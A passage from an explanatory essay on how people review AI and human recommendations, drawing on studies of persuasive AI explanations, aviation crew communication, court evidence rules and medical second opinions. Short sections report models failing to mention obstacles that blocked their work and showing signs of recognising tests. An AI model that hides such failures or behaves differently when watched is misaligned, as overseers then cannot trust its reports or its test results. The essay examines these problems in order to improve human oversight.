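The study does not show that models are worse than people in this respect, because it had no comparison group in which consultants challenged a human colleague. It also used GPT-4, which dates from 2023. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, raises the model's age and doubts that the task had a correct answer. If several brands were defensible investments, repeating the recommendation may have been reasonable. Downes adds that a business student might also defend their approach against a professor's expert judgment.

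Accounts of the study also differ on its size. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports 244 consultants. Walsh describes the 72 as consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output, so they may be a subset of the 244. If so, most of the 244 did not question the model in this way.

The two failures are compatible. A model might give up a correct answer to a short factual question and still defend a long business analysis, and the wording of the challenge probably matters too. Neither a retreat nor a spirited defence is good evidence for a reviewer until someone has measured how often each follows right and wrong answers.

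A reviewer can reduce the pressure by asking for the evidence on both sides without revealing a preference. Walsh also reports the researchers' advice to request neutral responses and to check facts outside the chat. They further recommend "judge agents", separate AI systems that criticise the first one's output. Such a system could catch some errors, but it may have the same weaknesses as the first model.

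### Whether written reasons improve review

Even an unfaithful explanation might help a reviewer, for example by pointing to a fact they had overlooked. Researchers could test this by giving some reviewers a recommendation alone and others the same recommendation with reasons, then comparing their decisions.

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with MIT Solve, which runs innovation challenges on social problems. In it, 72 experts and 156 community screeners made 3,002 decisions about 48 early-stage proposals. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw a language model's advice to pass or reject each proposal, and others saw the same advice with a written rationale.

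Ethical Psychology's *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) reprints the abstract of a later version of the paper. Evaluators with AI assistance were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with the model's recommendations than those without it. The effect was strongest when the recommendation was to reject. Both AI groups, one shown only the recommendation and the other also shown written reasons, made better decisions than the group without AI. The group shown reasons followed the recommendations more often than the other AI group but made no better decisions.

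The newest version is less favourable to explanations. Wright (2026), *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that bare recommendations improved decisions, while recommendations with written reasons did not. The reasons made evaluators more likely to follow advice to reject, even when it was wrong, so they turned down more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The paper attributes this to evaluators accepting persuasive text instead of checking for themselves, which made them less likely to override the model when they should have.

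In terms of the earlier formula, the explanations lowered the share of errors that reviewers caught (d). They may also have reduced false overrides (f), since reviewers followed the model more often, but not by enough to make decisions better than with the bare recommendation. In Mishra and colleagues' used-car study, by contrast, the gain from fewer false overrides outweighed the loss from catching fewer errors.

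The MIT Solve result depends on four human experts' judgment of which decisions were correct, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*. Their judgment is a reasonable standard for a first screening, but it can't establish which proposals would have succeeded. The evaluators also read rationales that came with the advice, and a reviewer who could ask follow-up questions might have found more errors.

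Another experiment, reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), found a smaller effect. Explanations from a language model somewhat increased people's reliance on an AI system's predictions but did not substantially change the accuracy of their decisions, regardless of how persuasive the explanations were. Some early evidence suggested that more persuasive explanations could make decisions worse.

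Reviewers may not ask for reasons. Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights* describes an experiment in which 363 business students set the rent for a fictitious holiday property. Each student chose a price, then received a recommendation from a human or AI adviser and could ask for an explanation. Only about half asked for one, and students with an AI adviser asked less often than those with a human adviser. The researchers suggest that people may expect not to understand an AI system's explanation. All the recommendations would have increased expected revenue, so the experiment could not test whether asking helped students to reject bad advice.

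Some people have an incentive not to ask why a model made its recommendation. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes research by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as loan officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000. They could see why an AI system had rated one borrower as riskier than another, which might have revealed that race or gender had played a part. Participants often declined to look, especially when their bonus depended on the loans being repaid. A shop that pays its reviewers for preventing fraud could similarly discourage them from reading the model's reasons.

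### What a model leaves out

A reviewer can only question what they know about. Suppose the fraud model tries to open the account history, gets an error message and recommends blocking the order anyway. A good colleague would probably mention that the history was unavailable. If the model's report leaves this out, the reviewer may assume that the history contained nothing unusual.

Recent models still make omissions of this kind, and a newer, more capable model can make them more often than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) compares two new models with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The new models scored about the same on most of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had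 blocked their work, such as a missing file.

OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions in Codex, its coding agent, by adding instructions. A shop could likewise require the fraud model to list every record it tried to open and whether it succeeded. Having the software produce that list from its own logs would be safer, because the reviewer wouldn't have to rely on the model's account.

### Rerunning and testing the model

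Reviewers can also learn about a model by changing one detail of a case and running the model again, without asking it to explain itself. This is almost impossible with a colleague, who will remember the first version and may guess the purpose of the second.

For the laptop order, a reviewer could replace the new delivery address with one the customer has used for years and leave everything else unchanged. The reviewer would run each version several times because the model's output varies.

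| Version of the order | Runs | Recommendations to block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 20 | 18 |
| Long-used delivery address | 20 | 5 |
| Different customer name | 20 | 17 |

Changing the address lowers the rate of blocking from 90% to 25%, so the address clearly matters. The reviewer has learned this without relying on the model's explanation. Changing the name makes no clear difference, but with only 20 runs of each version, the test could easily miss an effect of ten percentage points. To find out whether names affect the model's recommendations, the shop would need to repeat the test on many orders.

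This kind of test can establish that the address influenced the recommendation, but the reviewer still has to decide whether a new address is a good reason to block this customer. Some changes also produce unrealistic cases, such as an order from a ten-year-old account with no past purchases. The model may give such an order a strange recommendation, from which the reviewer can learn little about how the model treats real customers.

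Asking a model the same question repeatedly, without changing the wording, shows how stable its recommendation is. Each attempt should take place in a fresh session, because a model that can see its earlier answer may stay consistent with it. If 19 of 20 sessions recommend blocking the order, the recommendation is at least stable. If only 11 do, a reviewer who had seen just one of those 11 would not have known how close the call was.

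But stable recommendations can be wrong. If the model's training has led it to treat every unfamiliar address as a sign of theft, it will probably make the same mistake in all 20 sessions. Agreement across 20 sessions with one model is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among 20 people who reached their views separately and tend to make different mistakes.

The biggest advantage may be that the shop can test a model on thousands of cases whose outcomes it already knows. If an analyst gets 80% of 50 known cases right, the usual 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. With 5,000 cases, it is about one point. A test of that size can also reveal the model's weaknesses on unusual kinds of order. If only 1% of the cases are gifts sent abroad, the shop still has 50 of them to examine.

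The shop can use the same method to find out whether questioning the model is worthwhile. It can ask "How sure are you?" after each of the 5,000 recommendations and count how often the model expresses doubt when it is right and when it is wrong. It can also ask "Are you sure?" and count how often the model reverses correct and incorrect recommendations. Reviewers need these rates to interpret an answer, and the same rates are hard to learn about a colleague. If the model expresses doubt equally often whether it is right or wrong, reviewers can stop asking how sure it is.

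Such tests are limited by the known cases, which may include few honest customers whose payments the shop blocked. If the cases were public, the model may have been trained on them. Fraudsters change their methods, and developers update their models, so last year's results may no longer apply.

Some models also produce text that suggests they have recognised a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its test results will be a poor guide to everyday use. The shop can reduce this risk by mixing known cases into ordinary orders, in the same format.

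### Machine evidence in court

Courts face a similar problem when a party wants to use a computer's conclusion as evidence. In US federal law, the hearsay rule covers only statements by people. A program cannot take an oath, and questioning it in court may not reveal how it reached its conclusion.

In *Machine Testimony* (2017), Andrea Roth, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that the value of a machine's output as evidence can depend on the machine's credibility, much as the value of testimony depends on the witness's. A program may give false results because of its design, express a result ambiguously, or rely on poor analysis. Roth thought cross-examination was often the wrong remedy and proposed other safeguards, such as giving the opposing side access to the program before trial to test it with different inputs. A fraud reviewer can do something similar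 by changing the address and running the order again.

US rule-makers have since proposed a standard for such evidence. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* gives the text of the federal rule, which would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness and the same evidence would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. The judge would have to find that the evidence meets the existing test for experts in Rule 702, which requires it to help the court, rest on sufficient facts, and come from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The proposal exempts basic scientific instruments.

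Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes an example from the rule-makers' report in which an AI diagnostic report in a malpractice case concludes that a doctor missed a diagnosis. Under the proposal, the judge would have to assess whether the system was reliable before the jury could see the diagnostic report, and a fluent explanation from the system would not be enough.

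The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting. The comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026. Critics worried that the rule would make it easier to introduce AI evidence without a human expert. In a letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this." Roth also suggested replacing "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions", which would describe more precisely what the rule covers.

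The American Bar Association opposed the rule, arguing that the existing rules for experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance it. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the committee chose to gather more input, including at a small conference planned for the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect.

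Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, has proposed a different solution, which Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) summarises. Bellin thinks the existing rules work when an expert relies on an AI tool, because the expert has to show that the tool is reliable. But no rule squarely prevents an ordinary witness, such as a police officer, from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, although the officer generally could not repeat the same accusation from a bystander.

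Bellin would close the gap by extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Courts would then exclude some of these statements and admit others under the framework they already use for people. This would stop the officer from passing on an accusation that nobody in court could examine. But the hearsay rule developed around witnesses whom lawyers could question, and for a model, access to the system and a record of its errors would often be more informative than its answers. Under either proposal, the opposing side would still need the chance to test the model.

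## The cost of objecting, and the evidence from aircraft crews

A reviewer has to ask a question to learn from it. Suppose the fraud analyst who wants to block the $900 laptop order has fifteen years' experience and trained the reviewer, who suspects that the customer has just moved house. If the reviewer speaks up and is right, the shop keeps a customer, but if they are wrong, a respected colleague may think less of them. If they keep quiet, nobody will know they had doubts.

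Rank makes speaking up harder, because a question from a junior can sound like a challenge to a senior's authority. Equals may also hold back out of politeness. "Did you open the account history?" is a useful question, but it implies that the analyst might not have. A reviewer who objects when only 20% sure that something is wrong will usually find that nothing was.

In the earlier formula, d was the share of errors that review catches. To catch an error, the person checking has to notice it and say so, and then somebody has to act on what they said:

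d = share noticed × share of those raised × share of those acted on

If a reviewer notices 60% of errors, raises half of those, and gets a change in 80% of the cases they raise, review corrects 24% of errors. A reviewer with the final say doesn't need to persuade anyone, but the first officer on an airliner checks the captain's decisions without being able to overrule them, so all three rates affect how many errors are corrected.

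People who stay silent also withhold mistaken objections, which reduces false overrides. On an aircraft, the risk of staying silent usually outweighs this benefit. A mistaken objection might lead to a second approach that takes a few minutes and some fuel, while a missed error can kill everyone on board, so even a weak doubt is worth voicing. Aviation is unusually well documented, because investigators can often recover recordings of what a crew said before a crash.

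### United Airlines 173

On 28 December 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 was nearing Portland, Oregon, with 189 people on board when its crew had trouble with the landing gear. While the captain dealt with the gear and prepared for a possible emergency landing, the plane ran out of fuel and crashed about six nautical miles from the airport. Eight passengers, the flight engineer and a flight attendant died, according to *United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas, DC-8-61, N8082U*, a summary by the US National Transportation Safety Board.

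In its full report, the NTSB (1979) blamed the captain for failing to monitor the fuel and to respond properly to the crew's advisories about it. It concluded that the other two members of the flight crew had either not fully understood how critical the situation was or not managed to "successfully communicate their concern to the captain". In the second case, they either did not speak clearly enough or were not heard.

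### Training crews to challenge each other

United 173 helped prompt a new kind of training. *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, describes its history. Early airline captains worked largely alone, and the job favoured strong, independent personalities. Larger aircraft needed larger crews, but the old habits persisted. By the 1970s mechanical failures had become much rarer, and most new accidents involved mistakes by the crew. In one of them, Eastern Air Lines 401, a faulty landing gear indicator distracted the crew until the plane crashed.

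The training, which became known as crew resource management (CRM), teaches crews to use all the information, equipment and people available to them. Early courses borrowed from business schools and assessed pilots' personalities and leadership styles. Pilots did not much like these courses, which did not necessarily change what happened in the cockpit. Airlines gradually shifted to specific behaviours that instructors could teach and grade in a flight simulator.

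One CRM routine is "verbalize, verify, monitor". A pilot who is about to act announces it ("I intend to turn right") or asks about it ("Is the next turn to the right?"). The other pilot checks that the action fits the plan, and both then watch that it happens correctly. Critical checklists use a similar challenge-and-response format. Since the second pilot has to answer every time, saying "no, left" is part of the job and needn't sound like criticism. CRM also teaches that every crew will make errors, which reduces the stigma of pointing one out.

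Fixed limits can make objecting easier too. Airlines require an aircraft's speed, rate of descent and configuration to be within stated limits at set points during an approach, such as 500 feet above the ground. If they are not, the pilots should abandon the landing and try again, which is called a "go-around". A first officer can then point to a number on a gauge instead of questioning the captain's judgment.

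### Errors that nobody challenged

The NTSB (1994) studied 37 major accidents to US airliners from 1978 to 1990 in which the crew's actions were a cause or a contributing factor. The investigators identified 302 errors. Of these, 232 were primary errors, such as failing to extend the flaps before takeoff. The other 70 were failures by a second crew member to monitor or challenge a primary error.

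At least one such failure occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. Of the 70 failures, 53 let through an error that the NTSB had identified as a cause of the accident, and another 12 let through a contributing error. First officers were responsible for 54 of the 70.

Crews were much more likely to leave some kinds of error unchallenged than others:

| Type of primary error | Errors made | Recorded as unchallenged | Share |
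| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Procedural, such as skipping a checklist | 73 | 11 | 15% |
| Tactical decision, such as continuing a bad approach | 51 | 28 | 55% |
| Situational awareness, such as flying to the wrong altitude | 19 | 13 | 68% |

The true shares may be higher, because the investigators recorded a failure only when they had enough evidence for it, and they linked each failure to just one error.

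A first officer can easily point out a procedural error, since nobody will argue about the correction. To challenge a tactical decision, the first officer has to conclude that the captain has judged badly and then choose a moment to say so. Of the 28 unchallenged tactical errors, 20 were failures to act, such as not abandoning a landing. The NTSB pointed out that a failure to act may provide no clear cue for speaking up, and a first officer may wait in the hope that the captain will soon correct it.

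The captain was flying in more than 80% of these accidents, compared with about half of ordinary flights, on which pilots commonly take turns. That might mean errors are more dangerous when the junior pilot does the checking, but the NTSB drew no conclusion from it. The NTSB's summary of the study, *Safety Recommendation* (1994), warns that the 37 accidents are not necessarily representative of airline accidents in general.

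A bigger limitation is that the investigators could not tell whether a pilot had missed an error or had noticed it and kept quiet, so the study is weak evidence about deference. *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety* (Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes, 2002) gives reasons to think that many pilots did not notice. It cites an archive of observations from audited airline flights, in which crews did not detect 64% of unintentional errors. In a separate study of 200 incident reports, 89% of monitoring errors happened while pilots were busy with another task.

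Sumwalt and colleagues thought CRM courses had generally made pilots better at challenging each other but had taught them little about monitoring. US Airways, where two of them worked, renamed the "pilot not flying" the "pilot monitoring". Its simulator instructors also began introducing subtle faults, such as an autopilot that failed to level off at the right altitude. Trainees usually missed these at first but had learned to watch for them by about the third session.

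### Concerns that crews did voice

*Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) examines what crews said before a crash, using transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. The transcripts contain 14,128 turns of speech by captains, first officers and flight engineers. A turn counted as voicing a concern if the speaker raised a possible danger or said they were worried. Routine checklist exchanges did not count.

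By this measure, crews voiced a concern in all but two of the accidents. One of the two was Air India 182, which a bomb destroyed. On average, about 14% of the crew's turns contained a concern.

The researchers also scored how other people responded within the next three turns: −1 for disagreement, 0 for no response, 1 for verbal agreement and 2 for immediate action. The average was 0.89, so most responses were favourable. Responses were all favourable in 82 accidents and repeatedly poor in 33. Others responded less favourably to concerns from junior crew members than to those from captains. Crews that listened less well also voiced fewer concerns, but this accounted for only about 4% of the variation between accidents.

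Culture also seemed to matter. Junior crew members spoke up less, and captains more, at airlines from countries where people more readily accept unequal power. This suggests that rank can keep people quiet even when their own lives are at risk, although an airline's home country is a crude guide to its pilots' attitudes.

The NTSB found unchallenged errors in 84% of accidents, while Noort and colleagues found that almost every crew spoke up. These findings are compatible because the two studies measured different things. The NTSB started from a particular error and checked whether anyone had challenged it. Noort and colleagues counted any concern about any danger, including concerns that the captain raised. By their count, a crew that discussed the weather and a warning light had spoken up, even if no one said that the plane was too low.

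People also hint at their concerns. Before TWA 514 hit a mountain in 1974, the first officer said "I hate the altitude jumping around", and the captain did not respond. The remark counts as a voiced concern, but it is much less direct than telling the captain to climb.

A single flight, United 173, can support both findings. Near the end, the captain said they could not reach Troutdale, another airport nearby, and the first officer replied, "We can't make anything." The captain immediately told him to declare a mayday. Noort and colleagues use this exchange to illustrate immediate action, the best response on their scale, but the engines were already failing. The NTSB's 1994 study describes a very similar, unnamed accident in which the first officer did not express concern about the fuel in time.

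### Why accident records can't show how well speaking up works

A successful challenge usually prevents the accident that would have put the flight in the sample. Studies of accidents therefore leave out most of the cases in which speaking up worked. Among the 172 accidents, the odds that a crew had voiced a concern were 170 to 2, or 85 to 1. By Bayes' theorem, those odds equal

odds of voicing on all dangerous flights × P(accident | voiced) / P(accident | silent)

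If speaking up makes no difference to the risk of an accident, the odds that a crew speaks up are 85 to 1 on all dangerous flights, the same as on those that crashed. If it cuts the risk to a tenth, the odds on all dangerous flights must be 850 to 1. The transcripts are compatible with either, so speaking up may still reduce the risk even though crews nearly always did so before a crash.

The same gap makes it hard to judge CRM. After about 1981, when the training began to spread, responses to concerns became more favourable, but crews voiced fewer concerns. Noort and colleagues suggest that people have less need to repeat themselves when others listen, and that CRM may have prevented some accidents, which would have kept those crews out of the sample. Both trends appeared mainly in countries with less acceptance of hierarchy. Airlines adopted CRM at different times, and flying changed in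 other ways over the same decades, so the training may not have caused either trend.

### What good listening involves

In *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations*, Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) found 172 voiced concerns in 45 incidents, which included near misses as well as crashes. They sorted the responses by what the listener did. Some listeners acted on the concern, asked about it or added information. Others dismissed it or gave it only token attention.

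Listeners sometimes had good reason to decline a request, because the speaker was wrong or asked for something impossible. In 2001, an air traffic controller in Japan confused two aircraft and told the wrong one to descend, and the two planes nearly collided. A captain who gave in to every objection would catch more errors but also abandon more correct decisions. Pandolfo and colleagues therefore define good listening as engaging with the concern, whether or not the listener agrees with it.

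In a 2017 near miss, a sensible question failed to reveal a crew's mistake. The crew of Air Canada 759 lined up to land on a taxiway where other aircraft were waiting, believing that it was the runway. They saw lights ahead and asked the controller to confirm that they could land. The controller correctly told them that nobody else was on the runway, and they continued their approach to the taxiway. Then the crew of a waiting United aircraft said over the radio that the plane was lined up with the taxiway. The controller ordered Air Canada 759 to go around, and nobody was hurt.

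The crew had voiced a doubt and received an honest answer that made matters worse. If they had asked whether they were lined up with the runway, the controller might have noticed the mistake sooner.

In a larger analysis of 412 incidents, *Safety listening* (Pandolfo, 2025) found that good listening helped teams regain an accurate understanding of their situation, which made the incidents less severe. The analysis used records of real incidents, so part of the association may arise because crews find it easier to listen well when the problem is less serious.

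### Two people checking a machine

A model can't be offended, but overruling it can still have social consequences, for example if it means contradicting the manager who bought it. Removing those consequences would make reviewers more willing to raise the errors they notice, but they would not necessarily notice more of them, and they might not look as hard. In the Smith School experiment, for instance, students questioned an AI adviser less often than a human one.

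In another experiment for NASA, Skitka tested whether adding a second person would help. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs on the simulated flying task described earlier. The monitoring aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped monitor the display while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

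The pairs did no better than the students who worked alone. Across the whole experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, or 54%. If two people each followed 54% of wrong instructions, failed independently, and could each stop the other, a pair would follow only about 29%, or 1.8 out of six.

The second student was busy with arithmetic and may also have relied on the first to watch the gauges. Psychologists call this kind of reliance social loafing. Skitka cites earlier research in which people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors on a vigilance task. The pairs were students with randomly assigned roles, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of rank. Skitka also reports a parallel study of two-person crews in which automation bias persisted among professional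 pilots, but that study had no solo pilots for comparison.

Skitka tried other remedies in the same experiment. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions did not significantly reduce errors, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Teaching them about automation bias, including omission and commission errors, worked better. Those students followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. However, they missed as many of the events that the aid failed to announce. People can check an instruction when it appears, but they can catch an unannounced event only by watching the gauges all the time.

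The students might have followed the aid's wrong instructions because they saw the gauges but trusted the aid more, or because they never looked at the gauges. To find out, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario about a pilot who hears a bang and smells smoke. The flight computer reports that engine 1 is on fire and recommends shutting it down, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. The students made 18 choices, each with different information about the reliability of the computer and gauges and the distance to the nearest airport.

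On average, participants showed no preference for the computer, and they usually followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people in the flying task had probably failed to check the gauges. On this evidence, making people more comfortable contradicting a machine would do little good unless they also checked its recommendations.

### When objecting takes effort

Disagreeing with a machine can still take more work than agreeing with it. A fraud reviewer might accept the model's advice with one click but have to write a paragraph to reject it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a small burden of this kind with 2,784 people recruited online.

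The participants saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted, although the researchers had chosen the figures themselves. Participants had to say whether each figure was correct, and half of them also had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. The researchers used the first three tables to vary people's first impressions of the AI, and measured performance on the other seven. Four of those seven figures were wrong and three were right.

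People who had to supply a correction marked fewer figures as wrong. They missed more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics and time spent.

The extra work therefore lowered both the catch rate and the rate of false overrides, as embarrassment might with a human colleague. Beck and colleagues attribute the drop in corrections to people avoiding effort. Some participants may instead have looked for the right figure, found that the AI had given it, and changed their minds. That would be a benefit of the requirement and would explain part of the fall in false overrides.

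Effort was one obstacle, and the type of error was another. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. Participants who were more sceptical of AI were more accurate, because they caught enough extra errors to outweigh their extra false overrides. The experiment had no human adviser, so it can't establish whether effort discourages people more from questioning a machine than from questioning a colleague.

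Beck and colleagues suggest that when the loss of corrections is a problem, one group of people could judge the AI's answers while another supplies the corrections. Whether a shop should do this depends on how accurate its model is. Suppose that requiring a written reason lowers the catch rate by three percentage points and the false-override rate by four. With four wrong recommendations for every three right ones, as in the experiment, the two effects cancel. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the requirement would raise accuracy by about 3.7 points. It would still be a bad idea if missing an error did more than about 25 times as much harm as a false override, which is easy to imagine on an aircraft.

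## Independent judgment, and the evidence from medical second opinions

To question a recommendation or object to it, a reviewer needs some view of their own, which is harder to form once the recommendation is on the screen. A shop that wants another judgment on the $900 laptop order could get one in several ways. A second analyst could investigate from the beginning, phoning the customer and opening records the first analyst never looked at. This resembles a medical second opinion, in which another doctor sees the patient and may order new tests, often knowing what the first doctor thought. The second analyst could instead do a blind second reading, judging the same file without knowing the first analyst's conclusion. Or a reviewer could see the file together with the advice to block the order, and decide whether to accept that advice.

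A second opinion can correct a judgment that rested on too little information. A blind reading adds no information, but it stops one person's mistake from causing another's. A reviewer who sees the first conclusion usually works faster but may repeat any mistake in it.

### How shared errors weaken a check

Suppose two people read mammograms (X-rays of the breast), and each misses 20% of cancers. If their misses are independent, they both miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. More generally, if q is the share that each reader misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses:

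share that both miss = q² + ρq(1 − q)

The correlation is 0 if the two readers' misses are independent, and 1 if they always miss the same cancers. At a correlation of 0.5, both readers miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12% of cancers.

| Correlation between misses | Cancers both readers miss | Share of one reader's misses that the other catches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
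| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

The last column is the catch rate, d, from the earlier review formula. The readers are equally skilled in every row, but at a correlation of 0.5 the second reader catches only half as many of the first reader's errors as an independent reader would.

Copying is one cause of correlated errors, but readers who never communicate can also miss the same cancers because some are harder to see. Suppose each of two readers misses 5% of the easier half of cancers and 35% of the harder half. Each misses 20% overall, but 6.25% of cancers are missed by both, rather than the 4% expected if their errors were independent. Shared training and blurred images have a similar effect.

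Independence also leads to more false alarms if a screening programme recalls every woman whom either reader finds suspicious. Such a programme misses only the cancers that both readers miss, but it also recalls every healthy woman whom either reader wrongly flags. If each reader wrongly flags 5% of healthy women, the programme recalls 9.75% of them when the false alarms are independent and about 7.4% when they correlate at 0.5. A third reader who settles disagreements can prevent some of these recalls but may also reject a correct alarm.

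### Human second opinions

*Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (Van Such and colleagues, 2017) examined the records of 286 patients whom primary care staff had referred to the Mayo Clinic in 2009 and 2010. The final diagnosis was the same as the referral diagnosis in 12% of cases, a more precise version of it in 66%, and distinctly different in 21%.

Comparing two diagnoses can't establish which was right, so the study doesn't measure diagnostic error, although a Mayo Clinic news article presents it that way. Suppose the first doctor is right 80% of the time and the second 90%, their errors are independent, and there are only two possible diagnoses. They will disagree in 26% of cases. The second doctor will correct a mistake in 18% of all cases and replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one in 8%. Nearly a third of the changed diagnoses would therefore be wrong, even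 though the second doctor is more accurate.

The Mayo specialists probably did correct many diagnoses, since they had more resources and could build on earlier work. They also saw the patients later, when an illness may have become easier to recognise. In *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine*, a study of 173 patients at another clinic, the median gap between the last consultation and the second opinion was 97 days.

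Referred patients are also a selected group, because doctors rarely ask for help with a diagnosis that seems obvious. The 21% in the Mayo study is therefore weak evidence of how often primary care diagnoses are wrong in general. Selection was even stronger among the 173 patients, only 15% of whom arrived with any diagnosis.

How often a second opinion changes the diagnosis varies widely with the patients and the specialty. In the systematic review *Patient-initiated second medical consultations*, which covers patients who sought another opinion themselves, second doctors confirmed the diagnosis in 50% to 57% of cases and changed it in 13% to 15%. In *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology*, second opinions changed the diagnosis in 13 of 120 cancer cases enough to alter treatment in a way that reviewers expected to affect the patient's health. The share ranged from one in 30 for colorectal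 cancer to five in 30 for head and neck cancer.

For back pain, the choice of second doctor may matter a great deal. Lenza and colleagues, in *Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions*, compared surgeons' diagnoses with those that a rehabilitation doctor and an orthopaedic surgeon reached together. The diagnoses agreed for 53% of 485 patients, and 18% of the patients received a second diagnosis that did not involve the spine. The review *Second opinions for spinal surgery* compares this with another study, in which agreement was 96%. Where doctors disagree this much about what causes pain, low agreement may reflect different diagnostic habits as much as mistakes.

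### Reading without seeing the first answer

Breast screening provides much better evidence about independence, because many programmes have two people read every mammogram. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) analysed the records of 1,119,191 women screened at 43 centres in England. Each reader decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagreed, a third reader or a group decided, a step called arbitration. For 34% of the women, the software hid the first reader's decision from the second.

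If the first reader had recalled a woman attending her first screening, the second reader also recalled her 74.7% of the time when they could see that decision and 69.8% of the time when they could not. If the first reader had not recalled her, the second reader recalled her 2.3% of the time, whether or not they could see the decision. Second readers seem to have copied some decisions to recall, but there was no sign that seeing a colleague's decision not to recall reassured them.

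When the second reader copies the first reader's decision to recall a woman, the case usually skips arbitration because the two readers agree. A healthy woman may then have tests that an arbitrator would have spared her. Where second readers worked blind to the first reader's decision, 22.1% of the women recalled, with or without arbitration, had cancer, compared with 20.6% elsewhere. Screening caught almost the same share of all cancers in both groups, 82.4% with blind second readers and 82.6% elsewhere.

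Blinding may not have caused all of this difference, because nobody assigned it at random. First readers had no decision to copy, yet they also recalled slightly fewer women where second readers worked blind (5.09% against 5.35%). Those centres may have had more experienced staff or different patients. However, the six centres that used both methods also recalled fewer women when second readers worked blind.

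Cooper and colleagues contrast their results with a Dutch programme that recalled every woman about whom the readers disagreed. Blind reading there caught 83.1% of cancers, compared with 75.5% for open reading, but its false alarm rate was also higher, at 2.6% compared with 2.2%. Both increases are expected when a programme acts on either reader's suspicion. The benefit of independence therefore depends on what happens after a disagreement, so an organisation that collects two blind judgments also needs a good way to settle differences between them.

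In Scottish breast screening, second readers start blind but can choose to look at the first reader's opinion. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied 83,265 cases read by 11 people in various pairs. Second readers agreed more with first readers who had more experience than they did, and less with those who had less. The records did not include which second readers had looked, but the pattern suggests that readers deferred to experience. They could do so without the kind of embarrassing conversation a junior pilot faces when objecting to a captain. Deferring might improve a new reader's decisions, but it weakens the second check. The study found no significant link between agreement and cancer detection, but it had too few readers to rule one out.

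### Radiologists and wrong suggestions from AI

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the earlier opinion appears to come from a machine. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the system. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

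| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps are far larger than the five-point effect in England, but they do not prove that AI sways radiologists more than colleagues do, because they combine the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. The English readers were also deciding on real patients' cases, and most of them had no reason to expect a sudden run of bad advice.

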